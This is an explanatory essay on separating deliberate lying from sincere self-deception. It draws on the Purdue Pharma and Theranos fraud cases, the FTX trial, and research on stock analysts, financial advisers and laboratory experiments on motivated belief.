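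Foley did not change her mind so early. In July 2007, two months after Purdue's guilty plea, she wrote a letter supporting Goldenheim. Good's *Defense Memorandum Concerning Sentencing of Dr. Paul Goldenheim* (2007) cites the letter for the view that patients who took opioids as prescribed, with no history of addiction, very rarely became addicted. This suggests some experts still believed a version of Purdue's claim after Purdue admitted deceiving doctors.

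### What Purdue did after its first guilty plea

The 2007 settlement cost the company $600 million, which the US attorney told the Senate Judiciary Committee was 90% of its profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence. Purdue spent the next decade misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* reports that the company admitted claiming to have an effective programme against diversion, the leakage of its drugs to illegal users, while marketing opioids to more than 100 doctors and other providers whom it had good reason to suspect of supplying those users. It also admitted paying two doctors to prescribe more of its drugs.

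Sincere belief explains little of this, because Purdue had its own system for identifying suspicious prescribers. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, the *Information*, describes a prescriber in Nevada whom a pharmacist called the "Candyman". A representative first reported concerns in October 2009. In August 2010 Purdue told its sales force to stop visiting the prescriber, but it kept honouring discount cards for the prescriber's patients and resumed the visits in October 2011. After the first report, Purdue made about 371 visits and took in more than $4.9 million from the prescriber's OxyContin prescriptions, but never told the DEA about the prescriber.

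In 2010 Purdue introduced a version of OxyContin that was harder to crush. Prescribers on its do-not-visit list then wrote two-thirds fewer prescriptions for the drug, which was strong evidence that many of their patients had been abusing or selling the old tablets. Purdue continued to profit from the prescriptions that these prescribers still wrote.

### The Sacklers' sworn denials

In his 2015 testimony, Richard Sackler answered "I don't know" more than 100 times. When a lawyer for Kentucky asked whether Purdue's marketing had caused any of the state's addiction problems, he replied, "I don't believe so." In December 2020 his cousin Kathe Sackler told a congressional committee that, given what she knew at the time, she could find nothing she would have done differently. In 2021 Richard Sackler told a bankruptcy court that he, his family and Purdue bore no responsibility for the opioid crisis.

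These denials might be sincere. A man who wrote in 1999 that he had almost dedicated his life to OxyContin's success had a strong motive to believe in it. But he still had a fortune and his family's name to protect when he testified, so the belief he professed then is a poor test of his sincerity, unlike the continued belief of the Canadian financial advisers who had left their industry.

Sackler's other answers make him a less reliable witness to his own beliefs. In the 1990s he had encouraged Purdue's attempts to sell OxyContin in Germany without the usual narcotics controls. Robert Kaiko, who developed the drug, had warned him that people there would probably abuse it. When German officials refused, Sackler wrote that it had been "a good idea". Under oath he explained, "That's what I said, but I didn't mean it," and added that he had wanted to be polite to an employee. That may be true,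 but if he wrote things he didn't mean in order to be polite, his friendlier emails are no better as evidence of what he believed.

The strongest evidence against the family is what its members received, such as Udell's 1998 memo on MS Contin and the 1999 report of people snorting OxyContin. The government also alleged that in 2013 five Sacklers approved a plan to concentrate sales visits on extremely high-volume prescribers. The family paid $225 million to settle that civil claim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations* notes that no court had determined liability. Prosecutors have not charged any Sackler over OxyContin.

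### The 2026 sentence and the documents

A federal judge, Madeline Cox Arleo, sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026 for the crimes it had admitted in 2020. She called them "a purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme" (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*). The penalties were a $3.54 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture, about $5.5 billion in total. Under the plea deal, the federal government will collect $225 million of this, or 4%, to leave more money for the states, local governments and individuals who had sued.

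Those creditors are due to receive about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers over 15 years. Individual victims can expect roughly $8,000 to $16,000 each. Family members received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, though they said nearly half went to taxes for the business.

On 1 May 2026 a new company, Knoa Pharma, took over Purdue's business. *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by Davis Polk, which represented Purdue, explains that an independent foundation owns Knoa, which does not have to maximise its profits. The Sacklers have no stake in it. A court order also bars Knoa from marketing opioids, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). Knoa's managers therefore have much less reason than Purdue's had to deceive doctors or themselves.

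The settlement also requires the release of more than 30 million documents, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, which helps run a public archive of the opioid industry's papers. The documents had not yet been released when Arleo passed sentence. Purdue had often settled earlier suits on condition that its papers stayed secret, and in 2015 Kentucky agreed to destroy its copies. Richard Sackler's testimony survived in a court file, which the news organisation STAT sued to unseal.

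The documents already public revealed the emails about morphine and many of the early warnings. They also show how early Purdue saw that it could make money from treating ordinary chronic pain. In December 1994, a year before the FDA approved OxyContin, Friedman sent three of the Sacklers a memo, quoted by Worst Pills, Best Pills, about expanding into a market of 68.7 million prescriptions. KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma's Sales Pitch Downplayed Risks Of Opioid Addiction* reports from other internal records that the drug lost $452,000 in 1996 and made a pre-tax profit of $16.5 million in 1997, when Friedman and Sackler agreed not to correct the doctors.

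## Theranos and the defence of honest optimism

Like some of Purdue's executives, Elizabeth Holmes may have believed in the product she was selling. She founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003, at age 19, and ran it until 2018. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, its president and her romantic partner, ran it with her for much of that time. Her lawyers presented her as an honest optimist whose company had failed. She probably did expect her technology to work in the end. But she also gave investors false accounts of what Theranos had already done, and optimism about the technology could not have made her believe most of them.

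### What Theranos promised and what its machines could do

In the early 2010s Theranos announced that it could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. From the autumn of 2013 it offered them to customers of Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain. A small machine called the Edison was the only device of its own that it used on patients. In *USA v. Holmes*, the appeals court's ruling, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) records that Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples but ran only 12 of them on the Edison. It ran others on other companies' machines, some of which it had modified.

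Employees testified that the Edison kept failing quality control checks, in which a technician runs a sample whose correct value is known. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, put the failure rate at about one in four. One patient testified that her Theranos test was positive for HIV and that two later tests were negative. Federal inspectors visited in late 2015 and concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos then voided every patient result the Edison had produced.

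### Forecasts and statements of present fact

In 2010 nobody could be sure whether a small machine would one day run hundreds of tests on a drop of blood, but Holmes had some reason to think one would. That February she sent a list of common tests to Ian Gibbons, a senior Theranos scientist, and asked whether a planned device called the 4.0 could run them. He answered that "essentially all are possible". The exchange appears in her testimony, reproduced in Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes*. She also testified that her mentor at Stanford had called the development plans feasible. If she passed these opinions on to investors, she was not lying, though she may have been too hopeful.

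Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that a founder's device will work within three years. She privately thinks the chance is 40%, and she tells investors it is 60%. The bias gap is 30 points and the deception gap is 20. An outsider would struggle to prove either. Now suppose she tells investors that a drug company has approved the device when she knows it has not. Her own belief is accurate, so there is no bias gap and the whole error is deception.

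Much of what investors described at the trials was of the second kind. The table compares their evidence, as Nguyen summarises it, with what other witnesses and records showed.

| What investors heard or saw | What was true |
|---|---|
| Theranos ran its tests only on its own devices | It ran many on other companies' machines |
| Favourable reports carried the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough | Holmes had added the logos, and none of the companies had validated the technology |
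| The military was using the device | The military never used it to treat anyone on the battlefield |
| The Department of Defense had brought in $200 million of revenue | Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 |
| The partnership with Walgreens was growing | Walgreens was cutting back the number of shops |
| A machine in the room was testing the visitor's blood | The machine was running a "null protocol", and staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines |

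The drug company logos on Theranos's reports are the clearest evidence against the defence of honest optimism. Shane Weber, a Pfizer scientist, reviewed the technology in 2008 and decided that it was not ready for clinical use, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Shane Weber*. Holmes testified that nobody at Pfizer had sent her his report and that she had kept talking to other people there, so she may have sincerely thought that Pfizer liked her technology more than it did. But she had put the logos on the reports herself, and in emails to Walgreens she described those reports as the drug companies' own independent validation.

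Her statements about the military were more ambiguous. Theranos had done real work for the armed forces, and had sent a device to Africa, where it travelled on a military helicopter to test how it coped with harsh weather. An investor, Bryan Tolbert, recorded a conference call in December 2013. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by Balwani's lawyer Coopersmith, quotes Holmes's forecast on the call that putting such technology on a medical evacuation helicopter "has the potential to change the survival rates". She also said on the call that Theranos had been "doing a lot of work for special operations command" in connection with missions in remote areas. This may have been literally true of the trials, but it was paltering if she wanted her listeners to think that soldiers on missions were already relying on the device.

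A forecast can also be dishonest if the person making it knows something that rules it out. One investor, Lisa Peterson, received documents projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015. Theranos reported total income of about $1.9 million for that year. Holmes attributed the projections to assumptions in Balwani's financial model, and she may not have known all of them. But Balwani had told her in November 2013 that the company had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. At $2 million a week, the money would have lasted less than eight weeks. American securities law gives some forecasts special protection, but not in criminal cases.

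It is harder to tell what Holmes believed about the Edison's accuracy. This was a matter of present fact, but a founder without scientific training could have misjudged it. In 2016 Kingshuk Das, a new laboratory director, told her that the machines seemed never to have worked. She blamed the way the laboratory had run them. She could have said this to protect a belief she cherished or to protect a fraud.

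### The good faith defence and the unsold shares

Holmes's lawyer, Kevin Downey, built his closing argument around her state of mind. The Almanac (2021) reports that he kept returning to what she "believed" or "thought". When prosecutors said she had misled investors about Walgreens, he replied that there was no evidence she thought in 2014 that the contract would fall through. According to the trade blog Telecare Aware, he also showed the jury 11 successful partnerships with drug companies.

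His best-known argument was that Holmes did not behave like a fraudster. "Crooks cash out, criminals cover up, rats flee a sinking ship," he told the jury, whereas Holmes stayed until the end. Courthouse News reports that he stressed that she had never sold a share and had agreed to void thousands of tests when Das told her she needed to.

Prosecutors agreed that Elizabeth Holmes had worked hard and wanted Theranos to succeed, and they treated this as her motive for fraud. The prosecutor Jeffrey Schenk argued that she had lied because the company was running out of money. "She chose fraud over business failure," he said in a closing speech reported by KEYT. His colleague John Bostic told the jury that she had committed the crimes "because she was desperate for the company to succeed", BuzzFeed News reported.

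Bostic's answer seems right. Keeping shares is evidence that the owner does not think they are worthless, but much weaker evidence that she believes everything she has told other people about them. Investors valued Theranos at about $9 billion in 2014, and Holmes owned roughly half of it. Even if she had thought the technology had only a one in ten chance of working, a stake that might be worth $4.5 billion would have been worth keeping. But the stake would have value only if the company survived long enough to find out whether the technology worked, and it needed investors' money to do that. Someone in her position could therefore have had the same reason to keep her shares and to lie about the revenue.

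Holmes also could not have sold her shares quietly. Theranos did not trade on a stock exchange, so she would have had to find a buyer, who would have wondered why the founder was selling. Her failure to sell is therefore only weak evidence that she was sincere, although heavy selling in 2014 would have been strong evidence against her. The Canadian financial advisers' portfolios are better evidence of sincerity, because they could easily have bought different funds.

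Voiding the tests is even weaker evidence. The trial judge, Edward Davila, let the jury hear about it after implicitly finding that Theranos had not acted voluntarily, since the company was answering to a federal regulator. Investors also testified that Holmes "downplayed" the inspection to them in 2016.

### What the two juries decided

Davila tried Holmes and Balwani separately because Holmes said that Balwani had abused her. Holmes's jury reached its verdict in January 2022, and Balwani's in July. Both defendants faced the same 12 counts, though prosecutors dropped one of Holmes's during her trial.

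| Count | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 3–5 | Wire fraud against three investors who bought shares in late 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| 6–8 | Wire fraud against three investors who bought shares in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 9 | Wire fraud against a patient | Dropped | Guilty |
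| 10–12 | Wire fraud against patients | Not guilty | Guilty |

Holmes's convictions mean that all 12 jurors thought she intended to defraud the 2014 investors. They do not show which of her statements the jurors considered lies, and she could have intended fraud while sincerely believing in the technology. One juror, Wayne Kaatz, later told ABC News that the jury thought she still believed in it.

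The acquittals also do not show that Holmes thought the tests were accurate. The jurors needed only a reasonable doubt about her guilt, and they could have doubted many things besides her knowledge of the Edison's failures. She dealt with investors herself, but patients knew the company through its advertisements and pharmacies, and Balwani ran the laboratory. An honest mistake about accuracy would explain the acquittals, but so would a lack of evidence connecting her to what patients read.

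The jurors could not agree on the three counts from 2013, and their deadlock does not establish what she believed. They had heard Tolbert's recording and asked to hear it again during their deliberations. Some of them may have cared about the difference between a device that had "potential" on helicopters and one already flying on them. This could explain the deadlock on the count that concerned Tolbert better than the deadlock on the other two.

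Balwani's jury never heard the recording. Prosecutors relied on witnesses' memories instead, and the jury heard testimony that Holmes had described the devices as "employed on the medevac helicopters". Coopersmith says the appeals court acknowledged this to be "actually false", and suggests it helps explain why Balwani did worse than Holmes. It may have hurt him on the investor counts, but it cannot explain why he lost the patient counts. The obvious reason he lost those is that he oversaw the laboratory. Other evidence also connected him to the inaccurate results and the advertisements.

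Balwani had a stronger version of the argument about unsold shares, because he had put about $15 million of his own money into Theranos. His lawyers pointed out that he had never sold his shares either, but the jury convicted him on every count.

### The appeals and the request for clemency

Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the sentences and the repayment order. It agreed with the defendants that some former laboratory staff had given expert opinions without the checks that the rules of evidence require, but held that the mistake was harmless, partly because these witnesses would have qualified as experts and other employees had described the same problems. Nguyen added that Das's evidence that the machines were unreliable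 was not needed to prove that Holmes had misled investors about the company's finances, its use of other firms' machines, and its dealings with Walgreens, the military and the drug companies. On that reasoning, most of the case against her would have survived even if she had sincerely believed that the Edison worked.

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear Holmes's appeal in May 2025 and Balwani's that December. *Full 9th Circ. Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec Balwani's Appeal* (Atkins, 2025) reports that the court also amended its opinion to say there was "ample evidence" against Balwani even if prosecutors had failed to correct a witness's testimony. Balwani petitioned the US Supreme Court in May 2026, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reports that the justices declined to take the case.

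Holmes has asked President Trump to shorten her sentence. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reported the request in January, when she had almost six years left to serve. A court has separately reduced her term to 10 years and 3 months, according to Bower's *You Can See Everything Elizabeth Holmes Said Under Oath* (2026). She was still in prison in September 2026, when Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026) reported that she could move to a halfway house in August 2027.

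### Sam Bankman-Fried's claim of good faith

Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also told a jury that he had acted in good faith. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after his trading firm, Alameda Research, had spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. Weiss (2023), in *Lawyers swap closing statements in trial of Sam Bankman-Fried*, reports that the prosecution described a "pyramid of deceit" and the defence described "bad business judgments". The jury convicted him on all seven counts, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. Grinstein (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, reports that he applied for a pardon in June 2026.

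Bankman-Fried's defence differed from Holmes's. She could hardly dispute that the logos were false, so her lawyers emphasised her hopes. He claimed not to have known the facts at the time, and testified that he learned how much Alameda owed only shortly before the collapse. That would have been a good defence if true, but three of his closest colleagues, who had pleaded guilty, testified that he had known and had directed what they did. Prosecutors had no such witness against Holmes, so they relied more on what she had written, said and pasted into reports.

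Bankman-Fried's optimism also turned out to be partly justified. The people managing FTX's bankruptcy recovered enough to promise nearly all customers what their accounts were worth in dollars on the day it failed. He may have sincerely expected to pay everyone back. But just before the collapse, he told customers that FTX had enough to cover their holdings and did not invest their assets. Even if he expected to replace their money, he did not necessarily believe that it was unspent.

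### Whether investors understand "fake it till you make it"

Some people defend founders like Holmes by saying that everybody in Silicon Valley exaggerates and that investors know it. If so, her statements might have been false without misleading anyone. Holmes's lawyers made the related argument that the investors could have looked more closely at Theranos before investing.

The argument has some force for forecasts. If founders routinely triple their sales projections, an experienced investor can divide by three, and the only founder who suffers is the one who gave an honest figure. But she can't discount Pfizer's logo on a report in the same way, because Pfizer either endorsed the report or didn't. Investors use facts like this to decide how far to discount the founder's optimism.

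Theranos's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a shared understanding. If visitors had known that demonstrations were partly for show, staff would have had no need to test their blood secretly on other machines. Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Daniel Edlin* summarises a Theranos employee's testimony that the company concealed errors during demonstrations. Several investors testified that they would have made different decisions if they had known about the other companies' machines. They had lost money and so had reason to say this, but James Mattis, a retired general who sat on the Theranos board and invested about $85,000, gave similar evidence. According to Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts*, he did not recall anyone telling him that most tests relied on outside equipment. If a director did not know this, an ordinary investor could hardly have allowed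 for it.

Holmes may have thought that such exaggeration was normal. This would make her less unusual among founders but not sincere, because a person can think a lie is acceptable and still know it is false. The custom also could not excuse what Theranos told patients, because someone who buys a blood test in a pharmacy does not expect to have to discount the result.

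## Experiments and market data that separate lying from belief

The jurors who tried Elizabeth Holmes had to infer what she believed from her emails, her unsold shares and the logos she had added to reports. Researchers can sometimes get better evidence by finding or creating a situation in which a liar and a believer would behave differently. Some have used the records of stock analysts and financial advisers, and others have run laboratory experiments in which they can pay people for accurate private answers. They have found plenty of both lying and sincere motivated belief, sometimes in the same person within an hour.

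### Stock analysts who told two audiences different things

Analysts at investment banks publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, as well as forecasts of its earnings per share. Recommendations tend to be too favourable, especially when they come from an "affiliated" analyst, whose bank has recently helped the company sell shares to the public. The analyst may be flattering one of the bank's clients. He may also sincerely overrate the company, and his enthusiasm may be why the bank took it on.

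In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) separated lying from sincere belief by comparing analysts' stock recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both. One who only wants to please has more reason to inflate the recommendation, because different investors rely on it. Trading records from the New York Stock Exchange suggested that small investors took recommendations at face value, while large investors discounted them. Large investors also responded to changes in forecasts, which small investors ignored. An inflated recommendation therefore attracts small investors with little downside for the analyst, while an inflated forecast mainly harms the analyst's reputation with large investors.

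Affiliated analysts issued a "buy" or "strong buy" in 63% of their recommendations, compared with 54% for other analysts, yet their earnings forecasts were no higher. They also waited 36 days longer than other analysts before changing a favourable recommendation, but updated their forecasts about as quickly.

Affiliated analysts might cover different companies from other analysts, so the main test included only analysts who were affiliated with some companies and not with others. It used only recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. More favourable recommendations went with slightly higher forecasts when the analyst had no tie to the company, but with lower forecasts when the analyst had one. This is good but not overwhelming evidence of strategy, because chance alone would produce so strong a pattern about 4% of the time.

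The authors also scored each pair by subtracting the optimism of the forecast from the optimism of the recommendation. The recommendation was more optimistic in 56% of pairs, which they take as a sign that strategic distortion is widespread. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half the pairs would come out that way by chance if the two opinions were unrelated.

The tendency to repeat this pattern is more informative. When an analyst's recommendation had been more optimistic than his forecast, the same was true the next time he covered that stock in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for other analysts. Affiliated and unaffiliated analysts were almost equally likely to repeat it, so ties to the bank's clients do not explain all of it. An honest analyst could also have a lasting opinion that a stock is cheap despite weak earnings, and he would get a high score every time. But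 affiliated analysts' forecasts of long-term growth were also lower than other analysts', which is evidence against their merely being more optimistic about the more distant future.

An earnings forecast may also differ from what the analyst privately believes. Company managers like forecasts they can beat, and they press analysts to lower them shortly before the results come out. An analyst might sincerely think the shares are a good buy but forecast lower earnings than they expect, as a favour to the managers. The comparison is therefore good evidence that affiliated analysts tell at least one audience something they do not believe, but it doesn't show which one.

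### Canadian advisers who bought what they sold

The evidence that the Canadian financial advisers were sincere comes from their own savings. Linnainmaa and colleagues had data from two firms on 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. Some experts do avoid poor value when they spend their own money. A study they cite found that pharmacists and chefs, for example, tend to buy cheap own-label goods rather than national brands.

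The advisers did not do this. Linnainmaa and colleagues report in the published version that the funds in advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.44% a year, compared with 2.35% for those in their clients' portfolios. Also, when an adviser bought a new fund for himself, there was a 45% chance that at least one of his clients bought it in the same month. For the clients of a randomly chosen other adviser, the chance never rose above 4%.

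The correlation between advisers' and their clients' tendency to chase past returns was about 0.11 among advisers whose own portfolios were smallest relative to their clients', and about 0.36 among those whose portfolios were largest. If advisers were buying bad funds to win their clients' trust, the correlation should have been lower among those with the largest portfolios, because they had the most money to lose by doing so.

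More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the period, and nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old firm. Although they no longer had clients to impress, they replaced 53% of their holdings a year, up from 35% while they were advising. Their total fund charges fell by 0.14 percentage points, but only because they moved some money into bonds, and the funds they chose were still as expensive relative to similar funds as before.

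About a quarter of the firms' advisers had no personal account with their firm, and an adviser who secretly preferred cheap index funds could have held them elsewhere. Most of the advisers without accounts were beginners, though, and 91% of advisers who went on to advise more than 50 clients had an account. Three-quarters of clients' purchases were of funds their adviser neither bought nor held at the time, but the funds only advisers bought were slightly more expensive than those only clients bought, so the advisers were not keeping the cheaper funds for themselves.

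The authors do not claim that every adviser was sincere. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reported that conflicts of interest did matter and that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. The authors also have a conflict of interest, because five financial institutions gave data and C$55,000 in research support to the university where one of them, Alessandro Previtero, then worked. The finding that advisers mean well is convenient for such firms, though the finding that their advisers lose 3% a year is not.

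### Why one study found strategy and the other belief

The researchers had different records. Malmendier and Shanthikumar did not examine what analysts bought for themselves, and the Canadian advisers advised only one audience. Some analysts may have owned the shares they recommended, and some advisers might have spoken differently to a pension fund.

The two jobs also provide different feedback, which probably matters. An analyst's earnings forecast can be checked within months, and large investors can see whether it was right, so he has good reason to know the correct figure, even if he recommends the shares anyway. The adviser gets much vaguer feedback. When a fund lags the market, he can call it a bad year, and neither he nor his client may ever work out what an index fund would have earned, so he can go on believing in expensive funds for his whole career.

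The analyst study is also better evidence of what caused the distortion, because the same people behaved differently when their bank had a client to please. The Canadian study is strong evidence that the advisers were sincere but weak evidence that their financial stake shaped their beliefs, because they had the same habits before they joined the industry.

### How paying for a private answer reveals a belief

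Most experts leave no record of their beliefs as useful as a portfolio, and if asked what they privately think, they may repeat what they say in public. Economists therefore sometimes pay people for accurate private answers, using a rule that makes honest answers the most profitable.

Suppose a woman takes a test in a group of four and thinks there is a 60% chance that she came in the top two. An experimenter asks her to state that chance, and then a computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is lower than the figure she stated, she wins €3 only if she was in the top two. If it is higher, she gets a lottery ticket whose percentage chance of winning €3 is the number drawn.

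If she boasts and says 80%, the computer might draw 70. She must then bet on herself, with what she thinks is a 60% chance, when she could have had a ticket with a 70% chance. If she is modest and says 40%, it might draw 50, and she gets a ticket that is worse than a bet on herself. If s is the figure she states and b is the one she believes, both written as fractions:

chance of winning = s × b + (1 − s²) ÷ 2

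| What she states | Chance of winning, if she believes 60% | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% | €1.98 |
| 60% | 68% | €2.04 |
| 80% | 66% | €1.98 |
| 100% | 60% | €1.80 |

She does best by telling the truth, whether she likes or dislikes risk, because the prize is always €3 and only her chance of winning it changes.

The payment is a weaker safeguard than it seems, though. Exaggerating by 20 points costs her an average of six cents, and exaggerating by four points costs about a quarter of a cent. Someone who likes to call herself clever could easily afford that. The method probably works more because nobody who might reward her for exaggerating sees her answer than because exaggerating costs her money.

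### People who became more confident when confidence could pay

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele used this rule to test Trivers's theory of self-deception. They had 288 people in Munich solve pattern puzzles from an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they would soon have short face-to-face interviews with "employers" and could earn €15 by convincing an employer that they had finished in the top two of their group. The other half, who would later play the employers, did not know this yet. Everyone then privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two.

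The interviews could not have affected anyone's score, since nobody knew about them during the test. Someone who planned only to lie to the employers had no reason to give the computer a different answer. Even so, the people who knew about the interviews put their chance of finishing in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8%. The correct average was 50%, because half of every group finishes in the top two.

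The 4.2-point gap could easily have been due to chance, because it only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.049). The authors repeated the experiment with 400 people and found averages of 60.8% and 54.4% (p = 0.006). This second result makes the finding a good deal more convincing than most single results in this field.

In each interview, the contestant said one sentence giving their percentage chance of being in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study the contestant's face. By then everyone had received a hint about their result, and the contestants' private estimates had fallen to about 58%. The paper's regression results imply that they told the employers about 74%. Most contestants were lying, and the average deception gap was about 16 points. The average bias gap was about 8 points. Perhaps 4 of those 8 points came from expecting the interviews,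 since people who didn't know about them were overconfident too.

The hint also provided a way to test whether believing helps people persuade others. The computer showed each person a ball whose colour was right about their result three times out of four. Some people saw an encouraging ball by luck, which raised their confidence without changing how well they had done. Employers gave these people higher ratings. Each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by about 0.3 points, even after adjusting for the percentage the contestant had claimed. Something in the way confident people spoke or looked seems to have been persuasive.

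In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute course in spotting lies, and the contestants' confidence made no difference to them. This might mean a trained audience, such as a regulator, is harder to fool in this way, but the paper rightly draws no conclusion from it because only two of the 48 contestants in those sessions had seen an encouraging ball after a poor result.

The contestants may have inflated their private estimates without believing them, because they expected to boast in the interviews and did not want the experimenter to catch them contradicting themselves. To check this, the experimenters asked 200 contestants for another estimate after the interviews, without paying for accuracy. About a quarter repeated the exact figure they had just told an employer, but these people had not responded to the news of the interviews significantly more than the rest, as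 this explanation would predict. The news had a larger effect on people who thought that confidence wins interviews, which fits Trivers's theory, though the evidence for this difference is weak.

In the second experiment, some contestants learned about the interviews only after they had given their private estimates. By the end of the interviews, they were almost as confident as the contestants who had known from the start, so their confidence apparently rose within a few minutes.

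### Mock auditors and litigants

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays them. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked people to play auditors working for one side or the other in the valuation of a firm. The participants gave a public valuation and a private one, and the experimenters rewarded accuracy in the private one. If participants had been slanting the public figure on purpose, the private figure should have been closer to neutral. It stayed close to the public figure, so they seem to have believed their biased valuations.

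This suggests that auditors can favour their clients without being corrupt. It doesn't show that real auditors are never corrupt, because the participants had no fees to lose and no client to keep happy for years. People who have to give two figures may also want them to match.

Negotiators provide a different test because they lose money if they misjudge a dispute. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues had pairs of people bargain over a lawsuit about a road accident. One played the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same case file and lost money if they failed to settle. They also guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accurate guesses.

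Pairs of participants negotiated a settlement in a lawsuit between a motorcyclist and a driver. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the case file, and others learned them afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later. Bluffing is unlikely to explain this difference, because negotiators could bluff equally well in either group. Participants who read the file knowing they would represent the motorcyclist expected the judge to award more than those representing the driver did, and they turned down offers they should have taken.

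The bias cost people money, which makes it harder to explain as a bargaining tactic. It also suggests that making people pay for their mistakes does not eliminate self-deception, though it should reduce it in Bénabou and Tirole's model. The original experiment used a single case file, so a replication was useful. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found largely similar results.

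### Advisers who learn about the commission before or after the evidence

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) used the same change of order to study paid advice. People advised a client on which of two investments to choose and earned a commission that depended on their recommendation. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others afterwards. Those who learned about it first gave more biased advice.

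Whether advisers learn about their commission before or after they see the evidence should matter only to those who need to think that their advice is honest. An adviser who is simply lying will recommend whichever investment pays him in either case. Advisers who need to believe their own advice can interpret the evidence in favor of the investment that pays them if they know about the commission from the start. They find it harder to change their minds once they have privately decided that the other investment is better.

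Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, asked which order people would choose for themselves. Their experiments involved 9,323 advisers, mostly recruited online. Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Each product was an urn of five balls, and the client would receive the value of one ball drawn at random from the product they chose. Product A had three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing. Product B was equally likely to have four $2 balls or two.

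The adviser saw one ball from product B before making a recommendation, and earned an extra 15 cents for recommending a particular product. If the ball is worth nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that B is the good version from 50% to 25%. The client's chance of drawing a $2 ball from B then falls to 50%, compared with 60% from product A. If the commission is for B, an adviser who recommends B gains 15 cents and costs the client an average of 20 cents.

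When the choice was free, 45% of a general online sample asked to see the ball before learning about the commission, as did 55% of a group who said they worked in finance or law. Many of these people might not have cared either way, so the researchers also made one of the choices cost five cents. When seeing the ball first cost money, 30% still chose it. In a different group, 41% paid to learn about the commission first. A large minority will apparently pay to keep the commission from biasing their judgment, and an even larger one will pay for the chance to let it.

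The computer gave advisers the order they asked for three times out of four and the opposite order otherwise. When the evidence conflicted with the commission, advisers who asked for and got the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who asked for and got the ball first. This difference disappeared among advisers who got the opposite of what they asked for. If those who asked for the commission first had simply been greedy, they would have recommended the product that paid them whichever order they got.

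Philosophers have doubted that anyone can deceive herself on purpose, because knowing about the plan should stop it from working. These advisers came close to doing so. They can't have known exactly how they would misread the evidence, but they chose conditions that made misreading it more likely. When such an adviser tells the client that the product is good, she may have little or no deception gap, but she is still partly to blame for her bias gap because she paid five cents for those conditions.

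Attention may explain part of this result. People pay more attention to whatever they see first, so an adviser who sees the commission first may just take less notice of the ball. But Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found that the order made little or no difference when the commission and the evidence favored the same product, which suggests that self-interest plays a part. They also found that when advisers were asked how good product B was, they gave less weight to a ball that conflicted with their commission than to one that agreed with it. They describe the evidence that choosing to see the commission first strengthened this bias as "directional, though weak".

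The experiments also don't measure how many advisers simply lie, because an adviser who would take the commission in any order doesn't affect the comparison. The results show that some bad advice depends on self-deception, a more modest conclusion than people often draw from this research.

Lai, Wang and Yang (2026), a team in Taiwan, are repeating the study in a laboratory. They registered their version, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, in April 2026, and it is due to finish in February 2027. In the original, each adviser made one recommendation, and the researchers attached the commission to whichever product was worse for the client, without telling the advisers. In the new version, the commission will be unrelated to quality, and advisers will play 40 rounds and see how their clients fared. This should be a good test of whether the order of information still matters once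 advisers have some experience. The team plans to recruit about 300 participants, which it says is probably too few to test the findings about which order people choose.

### From fifteen cents to a career

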